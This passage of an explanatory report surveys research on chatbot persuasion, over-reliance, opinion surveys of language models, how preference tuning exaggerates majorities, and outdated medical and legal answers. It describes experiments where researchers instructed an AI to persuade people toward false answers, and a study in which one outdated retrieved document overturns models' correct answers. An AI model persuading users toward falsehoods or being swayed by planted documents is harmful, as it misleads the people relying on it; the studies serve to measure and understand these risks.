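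Jones and colleagues described every advisor neutrally, so no machine label could raise or lower trust, although 94 percent of the people who talked to the AI guessed that it was one. Among people who talked to a human, those who thought their advisor was an AI were about as likely to be persuaded as those who thought it was a person. The quality and length of the arguments therefore seem to explain the gap better than beliefs about machines do.

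Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which an assistant's record could not distort the result. In these, the AI persuaded people 81 percent of the time when it argued for the true answer and 71 percent when it argued for the false one. The researchers estimate that this gap grew with people's confidence, from about 1 percentage point for someone who was 50 percent confident to 17 points for someone who was 90 percent confident. It came mostly from people who already had the right answer and were hard to talk out of it.

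This is limited comfort, because people often ask chatbots about things they don't know. Participants' confidence was not a very good sign of knowledge either, as 45 percent of the answers they gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong. People who enjoy effortful thinking resisted persuasion better, but those who said they knew more about a subject did not. Shaw and Nave similarly found that faulty answers had less effect on people who enjoyed thinking and did well on a short intelligence test, and more effect on people with greater trust in AI.

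Jones and colleagues also suggest that the AI's advantage may have little to do with truth. The true answer was usually the one the model would have given by default, and the model may simply be more persuasive when it argues for that answer. If so, a chatbot that leans towards the most common view in its training text would be most convincing when it repeats that view, whether or not the view is correct. The experiments can't show whether the AI's advantage comes from the answer being true or from it being the model's default.

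### Questions that nobody marks

Jones and colleagues gave participants immediate, clear feedback from a source the participants had no reason to doubt. They point out that real-world feedback is often late, hard to interpret or missing, and that some questions, such as political and historical ones, are never decisively settled.

A user might ask a chatbot whether a higher minimum wage would reduce employment. If the government raises the wage, employment will also change for other reasons, and people will disagree about how much of the change the wage caused. Any verdict will come from an economist, a newspaper or a party that some users trust and others don't. No later event could settle whether the higher wage would be fair. People who ask such questions are mostly in the same position as the participants who received no feedback, and an assistant's record had no detectable effect on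 those participants.

The always-wrong assistant changed nearly half of people's confident answers about physics, but this does not show that a chatbot could change as many firm political opinions. The researchers had told the assistant to persuade, which chatbots do not do by default, and they did not pay participants for being right. They also warn that the results may not extend to views that are part of a person's identity. They report that agreement typically shifts by 5 to 15 percentage points in similar studies, many of which cover social and political questions. Someone with a firm opinion about abortion is also likely to be confident, and confidence was the best protection in all four experiments.

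People without an opinion have less of this protection. If a chatbot has the same effect on public questions as it had on film details, it could lead many people who would have answered "don't know" to adopt the answer it gives, without converting anyone who disagreed. None of these experiments tested that, and it might not happen, since most people can see that a question about a tax is different from one about a detail in a film. If it did, a survey that counted only changes from one side to the other would miss it.

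Outdated facts are easier to correct, because a user who checks an official page can see that a deadline or a rule has changed.

### Checking the answer

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 participants six factual questions, such as what year a country first recognized internet access as a basic right. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and half of the answers were wrong. Because most people can open a search engine while they use a chatbot, participants could check whatever they wanted, and a browser extension recorded which other pages they visited.

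Participants continued to over-rely on the chatbot. Some checked every answer and others checked none, and this difference was more closely related to their existing trust in chatbots than to the particular answer. Those who always checked were sometimes too suspicious because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot.

People who consulted a second AI were more accurate, while those who used ordinary web search were not. This result may overstate how much a second AI helps, because the researchers planted the wrong answers themselves, so another model was not particularly likely to repeat them. It might repeat a mistake that both models had learned from the same text.

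Participants also agreed with more wrong answers when the chatbot was warm than when it was neutral. Jones and colleagues similarly found in their transcripts that early flattery was associated with success in persuading people. But they had not assigned flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause.

### Paying people to be right

Paying participants for accuracy reduced reliance on bad advice in both sets of experiments that tried it, but it did not remove the harm. In Marcoccia and colleagues' third experiment, a reminder of the payment rule appeared with every question. Participants with the AI asked for its answer less often (4.5 times out of six, down from 5.3), declined more questions and got 16 percent right instead of 11. People without the AI got 27 percent right. Based on these averages, someone with the AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions under the payment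 rule, and someone without it would lose about 3 cents.

The AI sharply reduced the share of questions to which people said "I don't know", whether or not money was involved. Money raised that share by similar amounts with and without the AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues had expected the AI to weaken the effect of money.

Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback in their third experiment, with 450 participants. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. Of those who consulted a faulty chatbot, 42 percent rejected its answer, compared with 20 percent of the people who got neither payment nor feedback. They also followed correct answers slightly more often, so they had become more discerning rather than just more suspicious. Because the same people got both payment and feedback, the experiment can't separate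 the two effects.

The same measures also raised the break-even point, which is how often the chatbot had to be right before access to it helped. People with payment and feedback solved 64 percent of the puzzles alone, 81 percent with a correct chatbot and 46 percent with a faulty one, and their break-even point was about 53 percent. Without payment or feedback, the scores were 42, 69 and 31 percent, and the break-even point was about 31 percent. These estimates are rough because each person attempted only one puzzle alone. The break-even point was higher with payment and feedback because people who try harder do better on their own, so a mediocre AI helps them less.

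People rarely have this kind of incentive when they form opinions on public questions. An investor who follows bad advice loses money, but a person who adopts a mistaken view of a war usually faces no personal consequences.

### Hedging and declining to answer

Developers can change how a chatbot expresses doubt. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this wording when AI answers in search engines were still new. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half of the time. In half of the answers, some of these participants saw a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", and others saw an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but".

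First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less often and answer more questions correctly, apparently because they followed fewer wrong answers. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects, which could have been due to chance. Even so, Yazan and colleagues note that participants with the AI were less accurate overall than those without it.

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others. Random hedges could still help because half of the answers were wrong. If a chatbot were right 95 percent of the time, the same hedges would mostly put people off correct answers, so a more accurate model would have to hedge where it was likely to be wrong. A warning about political bias would serve a different purpose because it concerns which way an answer leans, not how likely it is to be correct.

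A chatbot can also decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. If Step 3.5 Flash had declined the film questions, people would have relied on their own knowledge and got more of them right. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (October 2026) asked whether sometimes declining makes a chatbot more or less influential when it does answer.

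In one study, 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions. One group got AI advice on all eight, while for the other group the AI withheld advice on two and showed the message "No advice available." The researchers then measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where both groups got advice.

Among the quarter or so of people who rated their own financial skills most highly, acceptance of advice was 38 percent when the AI always advised and 53 percent when it sometimes declined. Among everyone else, it was 73 and 68 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap among the self-rated experts arose because their acceptance fell over time when the AI always advised, a fall that occasional silence seems to have prevented. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the fall to the mental effort of weighing one recommendation after another,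 but in their analysis this effort accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the gap, leaving most of it unexplained.

All the advice in this experiment was correct, so accepting more of it was an improvement. But if an AI declines some questions and answers others wrongly, people who consider themselves knowledgeable may be more inclined to accept the wrong answers. The experiment also can't show how well declining to answer prevents errors, because the AI declined at random rather than when it was likely to be wrong.

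A developer can test how often a model gets factual questions wrong and have it decline to answer where the error rate is high. There is no such test for questions like whether a tax is fair. A chatbot could decline all contested questions, but the developer would first have to decide which ones count as contested.

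## Whose opinions language models give when polled

Researchers can compare a chatbot's answers with people's opinions even when no answer can be marked right or wrong, as with what makes a tax fair. They can give a language model the same carefully worded questions that polling organizations have asked thousands of people. The comparison shows whose answers the model's answers resemble, and how much of the disagreement among the people polled the model leaves out.

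### Giving a model a public opinion survey

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, developed a method that later researchers have adapted. They compiled 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, on subjects from guns to personal relationships, into a dataset called OpinionQA. The polls recorded the answers of US adults as a whole and of each of 60 groups, such as Democrats, Catholics and people aged 65 or over.

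A model assigns a probability to every option instead of picking one, as a person taking the survey does. The researchers asked each question with no extra context and recorded the probability of each letter (A, B, C or D) as the next piece of text. If 40 percent of Americans chose A, a model that perfectly represented the public would give A a probability of 40 percent.

Survey options usually run in order, for instance from "a great deal" to "not at all", and a near miss should count for less than an opposite answer. The researchers therefore numbered the options and calculated the least movement that would turn one set of answers into the other, which mathematicians call the Wasserstein distance. Moving everyone by one option costs 1. For a question with N options:

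similarity = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

The average over all questions is 1 if the two sets of answers are identical and 0 if they are at opposite ends of every scale.

This score can rank a model that spreads its answers evenly above one that always gives the most common answer. Suppose people split 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent across four options. A model that always gives the most common answer is at a distance of 1 from them and scores 0.67. A model that assigns 25 percent to every option is at a distance of 0.5 and scores 0.83, although its answers contain no information about what people think.

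### What the models answered in 2023

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and all nine matched the US public's opinions less closely than any of 60 demographic groups did. On most topics, the typical model was about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. Training models on human raters' preferences tended to make the match worse.

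The quirk in the score may explain part of that. Ada, a small model without preference tuning, was the best match for every group defined by politics or income, with scores between 0.79 and 0.83. It may have scored well because it spread its probability across the options. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a much larger tuned model, typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single option and scored between 0.66 and 0.72. These scores are close to those in the invented example, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model picked unpopular answers.

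The researchers checked this by comparing text-davinci-003 with an exaggerated version of each political group, in which almost everyone gave the group's most common answer. The model's answers were close to those of the exaggerated liberals and moderates. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent, higher than real Democrats gave him.

Tuning also changed which groups a model matched best. The untuned models were closest to people who were politically moderate, had lower incomes and were Protestant or Catholic. OpenAI's tuned models were closer to people who were liberal, well educated and well paid. These results are averages across topics, and even text-davinci-003 matched conservatives more closely on religion.

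The raters may have caused this shift. OpenAI had reported that the raters for an earlier project were mostly young people with college degrees, and almost none were over 65. But Santurkar and colleagues warn that nobody outside the company knows who rated answers for its commercial models. The raters also can't explain everything, because AI21's tuned model showed no such shift, and even the untuned models were a poor match for people over 65.

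All nine models are now obsolete. A multiple-choice survey answer may also differ from what a chatbot writes in conversation, where it can qualify its answer or avoid giving one. In the survey, the tuned models declined to answer as little as 1 or 2 percent of the time.

### Today's attitudes or yesterday's

Polls from a single year can't show whether models match the opinions people hold now or those they held some time ago, a question raised by the 2021 warnings about value lock-in. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, tested this with the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world about politics, religion and morals in seven waves since 1981. They found 75 suitable questions that appeared in all of the last three waves (about 2005 to 2009, 2010 to 2014 and 2017 to 2022).

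They asked each model to write down what percentage of the answers each option would get, rather than reading off its probabilities, which tend to be far more extreme than real opinion. They then used the same similarity score as Santurkar and colleagues. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 both came closest to the latest wave, and their scores also varied least from country to country in that wave.

This counts against the idea that models' answers reflect old attitudes. If decades of older text dominated those answers, an earlier survey wave should have matched them better. Liu and colleagues suggest that it didn't because the people who rate answers during a model's training reward those that suit current opinion, and because the spread of mobile internet and social media means far more text exists from recent years than from earlier ones. They did not test either explanation.

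But the way the researchers chose countries favored the latest wave. For each model, they kept only countries whose opinions in that wave it matched about as well as the worldwide average of human answers did. This is a little like picking the pupils who did well in the third of three exams and then finding that the group did best in the third. Using every country, or choosing countries by their fit to an earlier wave, would have been a fairer test.

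Another problem is that the prompt told the model to answer "based on your understanding of how humans may respond", so the experiment measured what the model could report about human opinion. A model could report that attitudes to divorce have softened and still give stern advice to a user who asks about leaving a marriage. And since the latest wave ended in 2022, the test can't detect a model that is a few years out of date.

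This is modest evidence against the lock-in worry, and it concerns only attitudes. A model that reflects current attitudes can still repeat a medical guideline that doctors have dropped.

### Majorities larger than the real ones

A model can correctly identify the majority opinion and still badly misjudge how many people hold it. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) asked GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 two questions from a large 2020 US election survey, one on abortion and one on unauthorized immigrants. "Das Man" is the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" whose views people adopt without reflection.

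Each time, the researchers told the model to answer as a voter of a particular sex, race, education and religion, such as a Hispanic Catholic man with a graduate degree. The survey contained 395 such combinations. In 40 percent of these groups, more than 95 percent of the real respondents gave the same answer about abortion. The answers from GPT-4 and the largest Llama model were that uniform for 80 percent of the groups. On immigration, the figure was 30 percent for the real respondents and close to 100 percent for GPT-4 and the two larger Llama models.

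The real gap is probably wider, because the figures for people overstate how much they agreed. The survey had 6,475 respondents, or about 16 per group on average, and a group with only one respondent is unanimous by definition. By this measure, the two smaller Llama models were no more lopsided than people on abortion, although Li and colleagues report less variety across the models' answers overall.

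The models also sometimes strongly favored an answer that was not a group's most common one. Always giving each group's most common answer on abortion would match a randomly chosen voter 56 percent of the time. GPT-4 matched 49 percent of the time, even though its answers were so lopsided.

The majority opinion GPT-4 gave changed with the amount of detail in the prompt. When Li and colleagues specified only the voter's sex, its main answer was that a woman should always be able to choose an abortion, as about half of the real respondents said. When they specified all four characteristics and added up the groups, its main answer was that the law should allow abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. A real survey's totals can't change in this way, because they are the sums of its groups.

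Li and colleagues think models exaggerate majorities because giving the commonest answer is the best way to match a user whose opinion is unknown. If a share pᵢ of people hold view i and a model gives that view with probability qᵢ, the chance of a match is:

p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ

If a model can't tell which view a user holds, its chance of matching that user is at most the share of people who hold the most common view. It reaches that limit by always giving the most common view. With a 55–45 split, always giving the majority view matches the user 55 percent of the time, and giving each view in proportion to its share matches the user 50.5 percent of the time.

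The proof is correct, but it doesn't describe how a model learns to predict text. That training penalizes the model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. The penalty is lowest when the model gives each continuation its true share, here 55 and 45 percent, so a perfectly trained predictor would preserve the split. This fits the 2023 results, where the model with near-certain answers was a tuned one, and suggests the cause may lie in preference tuning or in how a chatbot picks its words.

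### The same few arguments

Surveys force a model to choose an option, but in an essay it could set out an unusual position or give an unusual reason for a common one. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by people and models on the same questions. The human essays included 1,039 contributions to 195 *New York Times* debates, and the models were versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax, from five companies.

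The researchers used another model to extract each essay's main argument and judge whether any two arguments largely overlapped. Its judgments of overlap matched human annotators' 93 percent of the time. The human writers' main arguments were unique within their debate 65.3 percent of the time, compared with 3.4 percent for the models' arguments. In longer essays from *Boston Review*, a political magazine, the figures were 78.6 percent for the human writers and 18.4 percent for the models.

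One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued for keeping the hygiene that prevents disease and giving up the anxious pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers said much the same. Others wrote about religious purification, the history of soap advertising or the futility of trying to control a suburban household.

The newspaper had invited the human writers, presumably in part because they would disagree, and nine people chosen at random from the public might have repeated each other more. The researchers also reduced each model's several essays to one representative argument, which removed some of the model's variety. Memory of old debates is a less likely explanation, because the gap remained in six recent *Boston Review* forums, at 84.0 versus 35.6 percent.

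When Kim and colleagues told a model to produce a set of essays as different as possible, its coverage of the distinct arguments that people had made rose to about half. All five models together covered 73.9 percent, including 98.1 percent of the arguments that several people had made but only 67.8 percent of those that one person had made. Users can therefore get some unusual views by asking for them, though most presumably don't ask.

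In debates with two clear sides, 63 percent of the models' essays took a strong position, compared with 76 percent of the human writers' essays. This doesn't necessarily make the models less influential, because readers may find a moderate essay easy to accept.

### Where models agree and where they don't

An argument counted as unique only if no other model made it, so three models could have argued for a policy and two against it without any argument being unique. The 3.4 percent figure therefore doesn't show that all five models agreed.

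In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) measured agreement on the issues themselves. They took 107 disputed questions from ProCon, an Encyclopaedia Britannica website that sets out arguments for and against, and rewrote them as neutral choices between two positions. Five models from Anthropic, Google and Meta answered each question 90 times.

On 26 of the issues (24.3 percent), the models were almost unanimous, meaning no two of them differed by more than 10 percentage points in how often they chose the "pro" side. On 21 of these, nearly all the answers took the same side. For instance, every model always said that AI is beneficial for society. On the other five, each model split its answers between the two sides in similar proportions.

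On 12 issues, at least two models differed by more than 80 points. Claude Opus 4's answers strongly opposed school uniforms, unlike those of all the other models. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the five, answered every time that the US penny should stay in circulation, while most models answered that it should be withdrawn.

One outlier was enough to put an issue among the 12 or keep it out of the 26, and Llama 3.1 8B was often the outlier, so agreement among the larger models is probably more common than these counts suggest. But all five models chose the "pro" side on most issues, so some of the agreement may come from a tendency to answer yes. Triedman and Shmatikov also didn't compare the answers with public opinion, so most people may or may not share the near-unanimous ones.

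The researchers could change even a firm answer by adding arguments to the prompt, much as a web search adds text for a chatbot to read before it replies. Llama 3.1 405B opposed the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, every time it was given only arguments against the law. When the researchers added one argument in favor, it opposed the law 6.7 percent of the time. The position a chatbot takes on a contested question may therefore depend more on the web pages it finds than on its training.

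Claude Opus 4 often declined to take a side, for example in 83 percent of its answers on gun control. These refusals disappeared when the prompt included arguments, even when it gave the same number for each side.

### Wikipedia, Grokipedia and political leaning

If a model's political lean comes from its training text, training it on different text should change that lean. Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) tested this in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*. They gave two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models extra training on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI generates with its Grok model. Both sets of articles covered the same 52,304 subjects, so they differed mainly in how each encyclopedia treated them.

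The researchers then had each model debate simulated users whose outlooks ranged from radical left to radical right. Every type of user defended progressive positions in some debates and conservative ones in others, which separates the effect of the user's outlook from the effect of the position. The researchers mainly measured how often the model accepted or built on the user's argument.

The smaller model accepted left-leaning users' arguments 13.1 percentage points more often than right-leaning users' arguments after training on Wikipedia, but 1.2 points less often after training on Grokipedia. For the larger model, the gap was 8.6 points after training on Wikipedia and 0.1 points after training on Grokipedia.

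This measures how models treat the people they debate. Elbouanani and colleagues did not give the retrained models an opinion survey, so the models' own answers may have shifted by more or less than this. Extra training on political articles alone also influences a model much more than the same articles would if they were mixed into its usual training data. Still, a developer could change these models' political lean without any change in what the public thinks.

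### How preference tuning enlarges a majority

Preference tuning can turn a narrow majority among raters into near-certainty, and the mathematics is fairly simple. Raters first compare pairs of answers. The developer then gives each answer a score, called its reward, so that the scores predict the raters' choices:

share who prefer answer 1 = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two answers. If raters split evenly, the rewards are equal. The larger the majority for answer 1, the further r₁ is above r₂.

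In the last step, further training raises the average reward of the model's answers, with a penalty for moving away from the model's original probabilities. A number called beta (β) sets the size of the penalty, so a large beta keeps the model close to its starting point. The best possible balance between reward and penalty is:

tuned probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the final step is to scale the results to add up to 100 percent. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut that skips the separate reward scores, is designed to produce the same result.

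Dividing the reward by a small beta magnifies differences between answers. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and 55 percent of raters prefer the first. The odds in its favor among raters are 55 to 45, or about 1.22. Tuning raises these odds to the power 1/β:

| Beta | Odds for the first answer | How often the tuned model gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55/45 ≈ 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.1 | (55/45)¹⁰ ≈ 7.4 | 88% |
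| 0.05 | (55/45)²⁰ ≈ 55 | 98% |

These numbers illustrate the formula and do not describe any particular chatbot. The way a chatbot picks its words can exaggerate a majority further. If it always chose the most likely answer, it would give the first answer 100 percent of the time at every beta in the table.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses this result to explain why tuned models give such uniform answers. It reports that developers typically set beta between 0.01 and 0.1. If 80 percent of raters prefer an answer, a beta of 0.1 is enough to make the model give that answer 99.9999 percent of the time.

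The starting probability also matters. Suppose the answer that 55 percent of raters prefer is rare in the training text and starts at 10 percent. At a beta of 0.1, tuning raises it to about 45 percent, so the view that was common in the text remains slightly more likely. At a beta of 0.05, tuning raises it to 86 percent, and the raters' majority view becomes more likely. Whether a chatbot favors the majority view of its training text or of its raters can therefore depend on a technical setting that users never see.

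The formula describes an ideal end point, which a model may not reach in real training. Raters also usually compare whole answers rather than bare opinions. These answers differ in clarity, length and tone, so raters may score a political view higher or lower because of how it is written. Developers' rules about contested subjects also affect the opinions a model gives.

Some evidence suggests that reward models, which are programs that learn from human preferences to score answers, favor common arguments. Kim and colleagues gave two reward models pairs of human essays from the same debate, where one essay made an argument that others had also made and the other made a unique one. The first model favored the common argument in 75 percent of debates and the second in 67 percent. Common arguments may simply be better on average, and an evaluator that scored only argument quality also favored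 them, in 62 percent of debates. But a developer who used either reward model to train a chatbot would be training it to make fewer unusual arguments, including good ones.

### Training for more varied answers

Slocum and colleagues also propose a remedy, which they call Soft Preference Learning. They point out that the usual penalty does two jobs at once. It keeps the model's answers close to what the starting model would write, and it keeps them varied. Their method gives each job its own setting, with beta controlling closeness and alpha (α) controlling variety:

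tuned probability ∝ (starting probability)^(β/α) × exp(reward / α)

When alpha equals beta, this is ordinary preference tuning. When alpha is 1 and the answers start out equal, the model gives each answer as often as raters prefer it, so the 55 percent majority stays at 55 percent. With an intermediate setting, such as a beta of 0.1 and an alpha of 0.2, the model in the example would give the majority answer 73 percent of the time instead of 88.

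The researchers tested Soft Preference Learning on small models from the French company Mistral. The usual way to get more varied text is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, but the text soon turns to nonsense. Soft Preference Learning gave more variety than raising the temperature did for the same loss of quality. It also made the models' confidence in their answers to factual questions more realistic.

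As the researchers raised alpha to make the answers more varied, answer quality eventually fell, and the best results came from settings well short of full proportionality. Ordinary tuning did better on easy and medium math problems. The varied models did better only on hard problems where they could make many attempts, up to 128. Many attempts are useful to a program that can check its own solutions, but a person who asks a chatbot one question gets only one attempt.

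Some disagreement among raters is also error. In the data that Slocum and colleagues used for some of their tests, raters disagreed 37 percent of the time, and researchers think much of this was noise. When disagreement comes from error, exaggerating the majority view helps cancel out individual mistakes, as a vote does. If a fifth of raters prefer an answer with a wrong drug dose, a chatbot shouldn't give that dose to a fifth of its users. The method can't distinguish careless raters from those who hold a minority view, so a developer would have to decide which questions should get varied answers.

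If a chatbot gave different users different answers to contested questions, it would push users as a group less toward any one view, even if each user read a one-sided answer. A chatbot could also describe the main views in a single answer, which the formula allows but doesn't require.

### Which majority the answers track

Language models' answers do not reliably match majority opinion in any public that researchers have measured. The 2023 models matched US public opinion poorly, and later evidence shows no closer match for other countries or particular groups.

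Liu and colleagues compared models' answers with those of people in 66 countries and regions in the latest World Values Survey. DeepSeek-R1's answers were most similar to those from the United States (similarity score 0.897) and Chile (0.895) and least similar to those from Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). They were not especially close to China's, although a Chinese company made the model. The researchers think the model gives something like an average across countries. Writing the prompt in a country's own language brought models closer to that country in more than 82 percent of the comparisons, so the same model may give somewhat different opinions to users writing in German and in English.

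Describing a person's background in the prompt seems to matter less. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared a model's answers with Pew polls and found that replacing the whole demographic identity in the prompt moved the answers by less than 2 percent of their error. If the answers were 20 points away from a group's real opinions, a completely different identity would move them by less than half a point, and not reliably in the right direction. Particular details can have a much larger effect on some questions, as when GPT-4's answer about abortion changed in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

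*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on what the law should count as reasonable. Strong matches between a model and one group on a particular question were fairly rare. But small differences added up over many questions, and they ran in much the same direction for every family of models, which looks like a slight shared lean.

The majority view behind these answers is most likely that of the raters, combined with views common in the training text and adjusted by the developer's rules. The formula predicts this, and the shift in OpenAI's models towards the views of educated liberals in 2023 fits it. But the evidence is indirect because companies rarely publish what their raters believe. A proper test would give the raters and the model the same opinion survey, before and after tuning.

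Matching public opinion would not always improve a model's answers, because experts sometimes know better. Questions on which informed people disagree are harder, because a tuned model may give the same answer almost every time even when its own raters split 55 to 45.

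## Medical and legal answers after the guidance has changed

Outdated answers are easiest to study in medicine and law, where guidelines and statutes have dates. Researchers mostly test the answers without showing them to patients or clients, so they can measure how often models give old advice, but not how many people act on it.

### Three ways an answer goes stale

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) describe a typical stale answer. They asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, in a roundabout way, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood needed any intervention. The model based its answer on US workplace standards, which set higher, less protective thresholds, without expressing doubt. The European Union had made 15 micrograms its limit in February 2024, so the answer was out of date for a reader in Europe, though US standards may still be the relevant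 ones for an American.

A change like this can lead to a stale answer in three ways:

- The change comes after the model's knowledge cutoff. This is the likely explanation for Llama 3.1, whose training text seems to end in late 2023.
- The change is in the training text, but older documents, such as decades of pages with higher lead limits, outnumber it.
- Retrieval brings back an old document, and the chatbot answers from it even if it would have given the new limit without searching.

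The first two can be hard to tell apart, because a model's knowledge often becomes sparse before its cutoff date. Pęzik and colleagues asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and scored each answer from 0 to 2. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Its developer, Anthropic, gives January 2025 as the cutoff. Part of the first drop may reflect caution, since the share of questions the model declined to answer also rose, from 29 to 47 percent.

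### Statutes amended after the cutoff

German law provides a clean test of the first route. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) uses questions about provisions that had changed. A language model wrote the questions, and legal experts rejected more than half of them. Of the 312 they kept, 115 concern amendments made after November 1, 2024, by which time the training text of the two models tested on them had ended.

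In one question, a tenant emails an objection to a notice of termination in February 2025, and the landlord replies that only a signed letter counts. The landlord would have been right before January 1, 2025, but an email has been enough since then.

The table shows how often each model reached the right outcome and how often its legal reasoning earned full marks. "Dated statutes" means the system read the date in the question and searched only the versions of the law in force on that day. Prior and colleagues tried two ways of doing this, which worked about equally well.

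| Model | Source of information | Right outcome | Full marks for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Training only | 40% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Web search | 47% | 3% |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Dated statutes | 83% | 46–50% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Training only | 24% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Web search | 63% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Dated statutes | 83–87% | 50–51% |

Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would be right about half the time. Without retrieval, both models did worse than that. This makes sense because the questions were designed so that the old and new rules give different results. The zeros for reasoning slightly understate how well the models did, since they count only perfect scores. ChatGPT-5.1 averaged about 0.2 out of 1 for reasoning.

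The prompt told each model to rely only on the legal texts supplied and to reply with a set sentence if it had too little information. The training-only condition supplied no texts, yet ChatGPT-5.1 never used the sentence, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 used it 22 times. Those replies explain only part of Claude's lower score, because it was right on just 30 percent of the questions it did answer. If many tenants asked ChatGPT-5.1 about the email without search, they could all make the same mistake.

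Courts often have to apply the law as it stood when something happened, so preferring the newest rule would not solve the problem. In March 2017, German police generally needed a judge's order to take blood from a suspected drunk driver, but the law dropped that requirement in August. On questions where the older version governs, the newer Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome 35 percent of the time from training alone, 64 percent with web search and 79 to 81 percent with dated statutes. Web search was much less reliable for events before late 2014 than for later ones, probably because search engines favor current pages.

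The dated statutes worked well partly because every question contained a date. A tenant who types "my landlord says my email doesn't count" has not given one, so a real system would have to ask for the date or assume one. It would also need a reliable record of old versions of the statutes. Germany has no official, machine-readable record of these, so Prior and colleagues used a private website.

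### New rules are often easier for models than old ones

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that models favoured new medical recommendations over superseded ones, the opposite of what would be expected if old documents outweighed new ones in the training text. Its test, TempoMed-Bench, has 721 multiple-choice questions about guidelines that changed, each offering the new recommendation, the old one, two wrong alternatives and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the new recommendation 71 percent of the time and the old one 15 percent.

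The researchers then asked for the old advice by changing only the year in the question. One question describes a Korean woman with a body mass index of 24.2, a large waist, diabetes and a fatty liver. She is not obese under the Korean obesity society's 2022 guideline, because her index is below 25, but she is obese under the 2024 guideline, which also considers waist size and related illness. The models' accuracy on the old guidance was only 25 to 54 percent of their accuracy on the current guidance.

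This fits the finding by Liu and colleagues that models' reports of public attitudes best matched the latest survey wave. It also helps most patients, who want to know what doctors recommend now, but is less useful to a doctor reviewing a decision from 2022.

But "current" here means the latest version of each guideline, and some of those date back to 2008, so models had years of text from which to learn the older ones. Accuracy was steadily lower for more recent guidelines, with no sudden drop at the cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidance appears less often in training text, which is the second route, but they did not count the documents. The multiple-choice format may also favor new advice. A language model wrote the options, and in one published example, on radiotherapy safety checklists, the new recommendation is also the longest and most elaborate option.

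Models also lack a clear timeline of changes in guidance. Guan and colleagues took guidelines with one old and one new version and asked models whether each version's advice was right for each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old advice to the new at about the right year in only 4 percent of cases. Its answers usually flipped back and forth with no clear pattern.

### When an old document overturns a right answer

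Retrieval can improve an answer or make it worse. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and online platform rules. For instance, doctors once routinely gave beta-blockers after a heart attack even to patients whose hearts still pumped normally, but guidelines have since withdrawn or narrowed that advice. In law, the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, ending four decades in which judges deferred to federal agencies' reading of unclear statutes.

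When given no documents, all 12 models did worse on recent medical reversals than on long-settled ones. GPT-4o scored 100 percent on the long-settled reversals and 76 percent on the recent ones, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 100 and 87 percent. The two sets contained different questions, so the recent ones may simply have been harder.

The main experiment used only questions that a model had answered correctly by itself. Ahmed and colleagues added one outdated document and counted how often the answer became wrong. They did this with four open models, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family:

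| Field | Right answers overturned |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 66–91% |
| Platform rules | 41–54% |
| Law | 20–62% |
| Software | 17–35% |

GPT-5.5 knew nearly all the medical answers, but one outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 it had right. Good knowledge was little protection.

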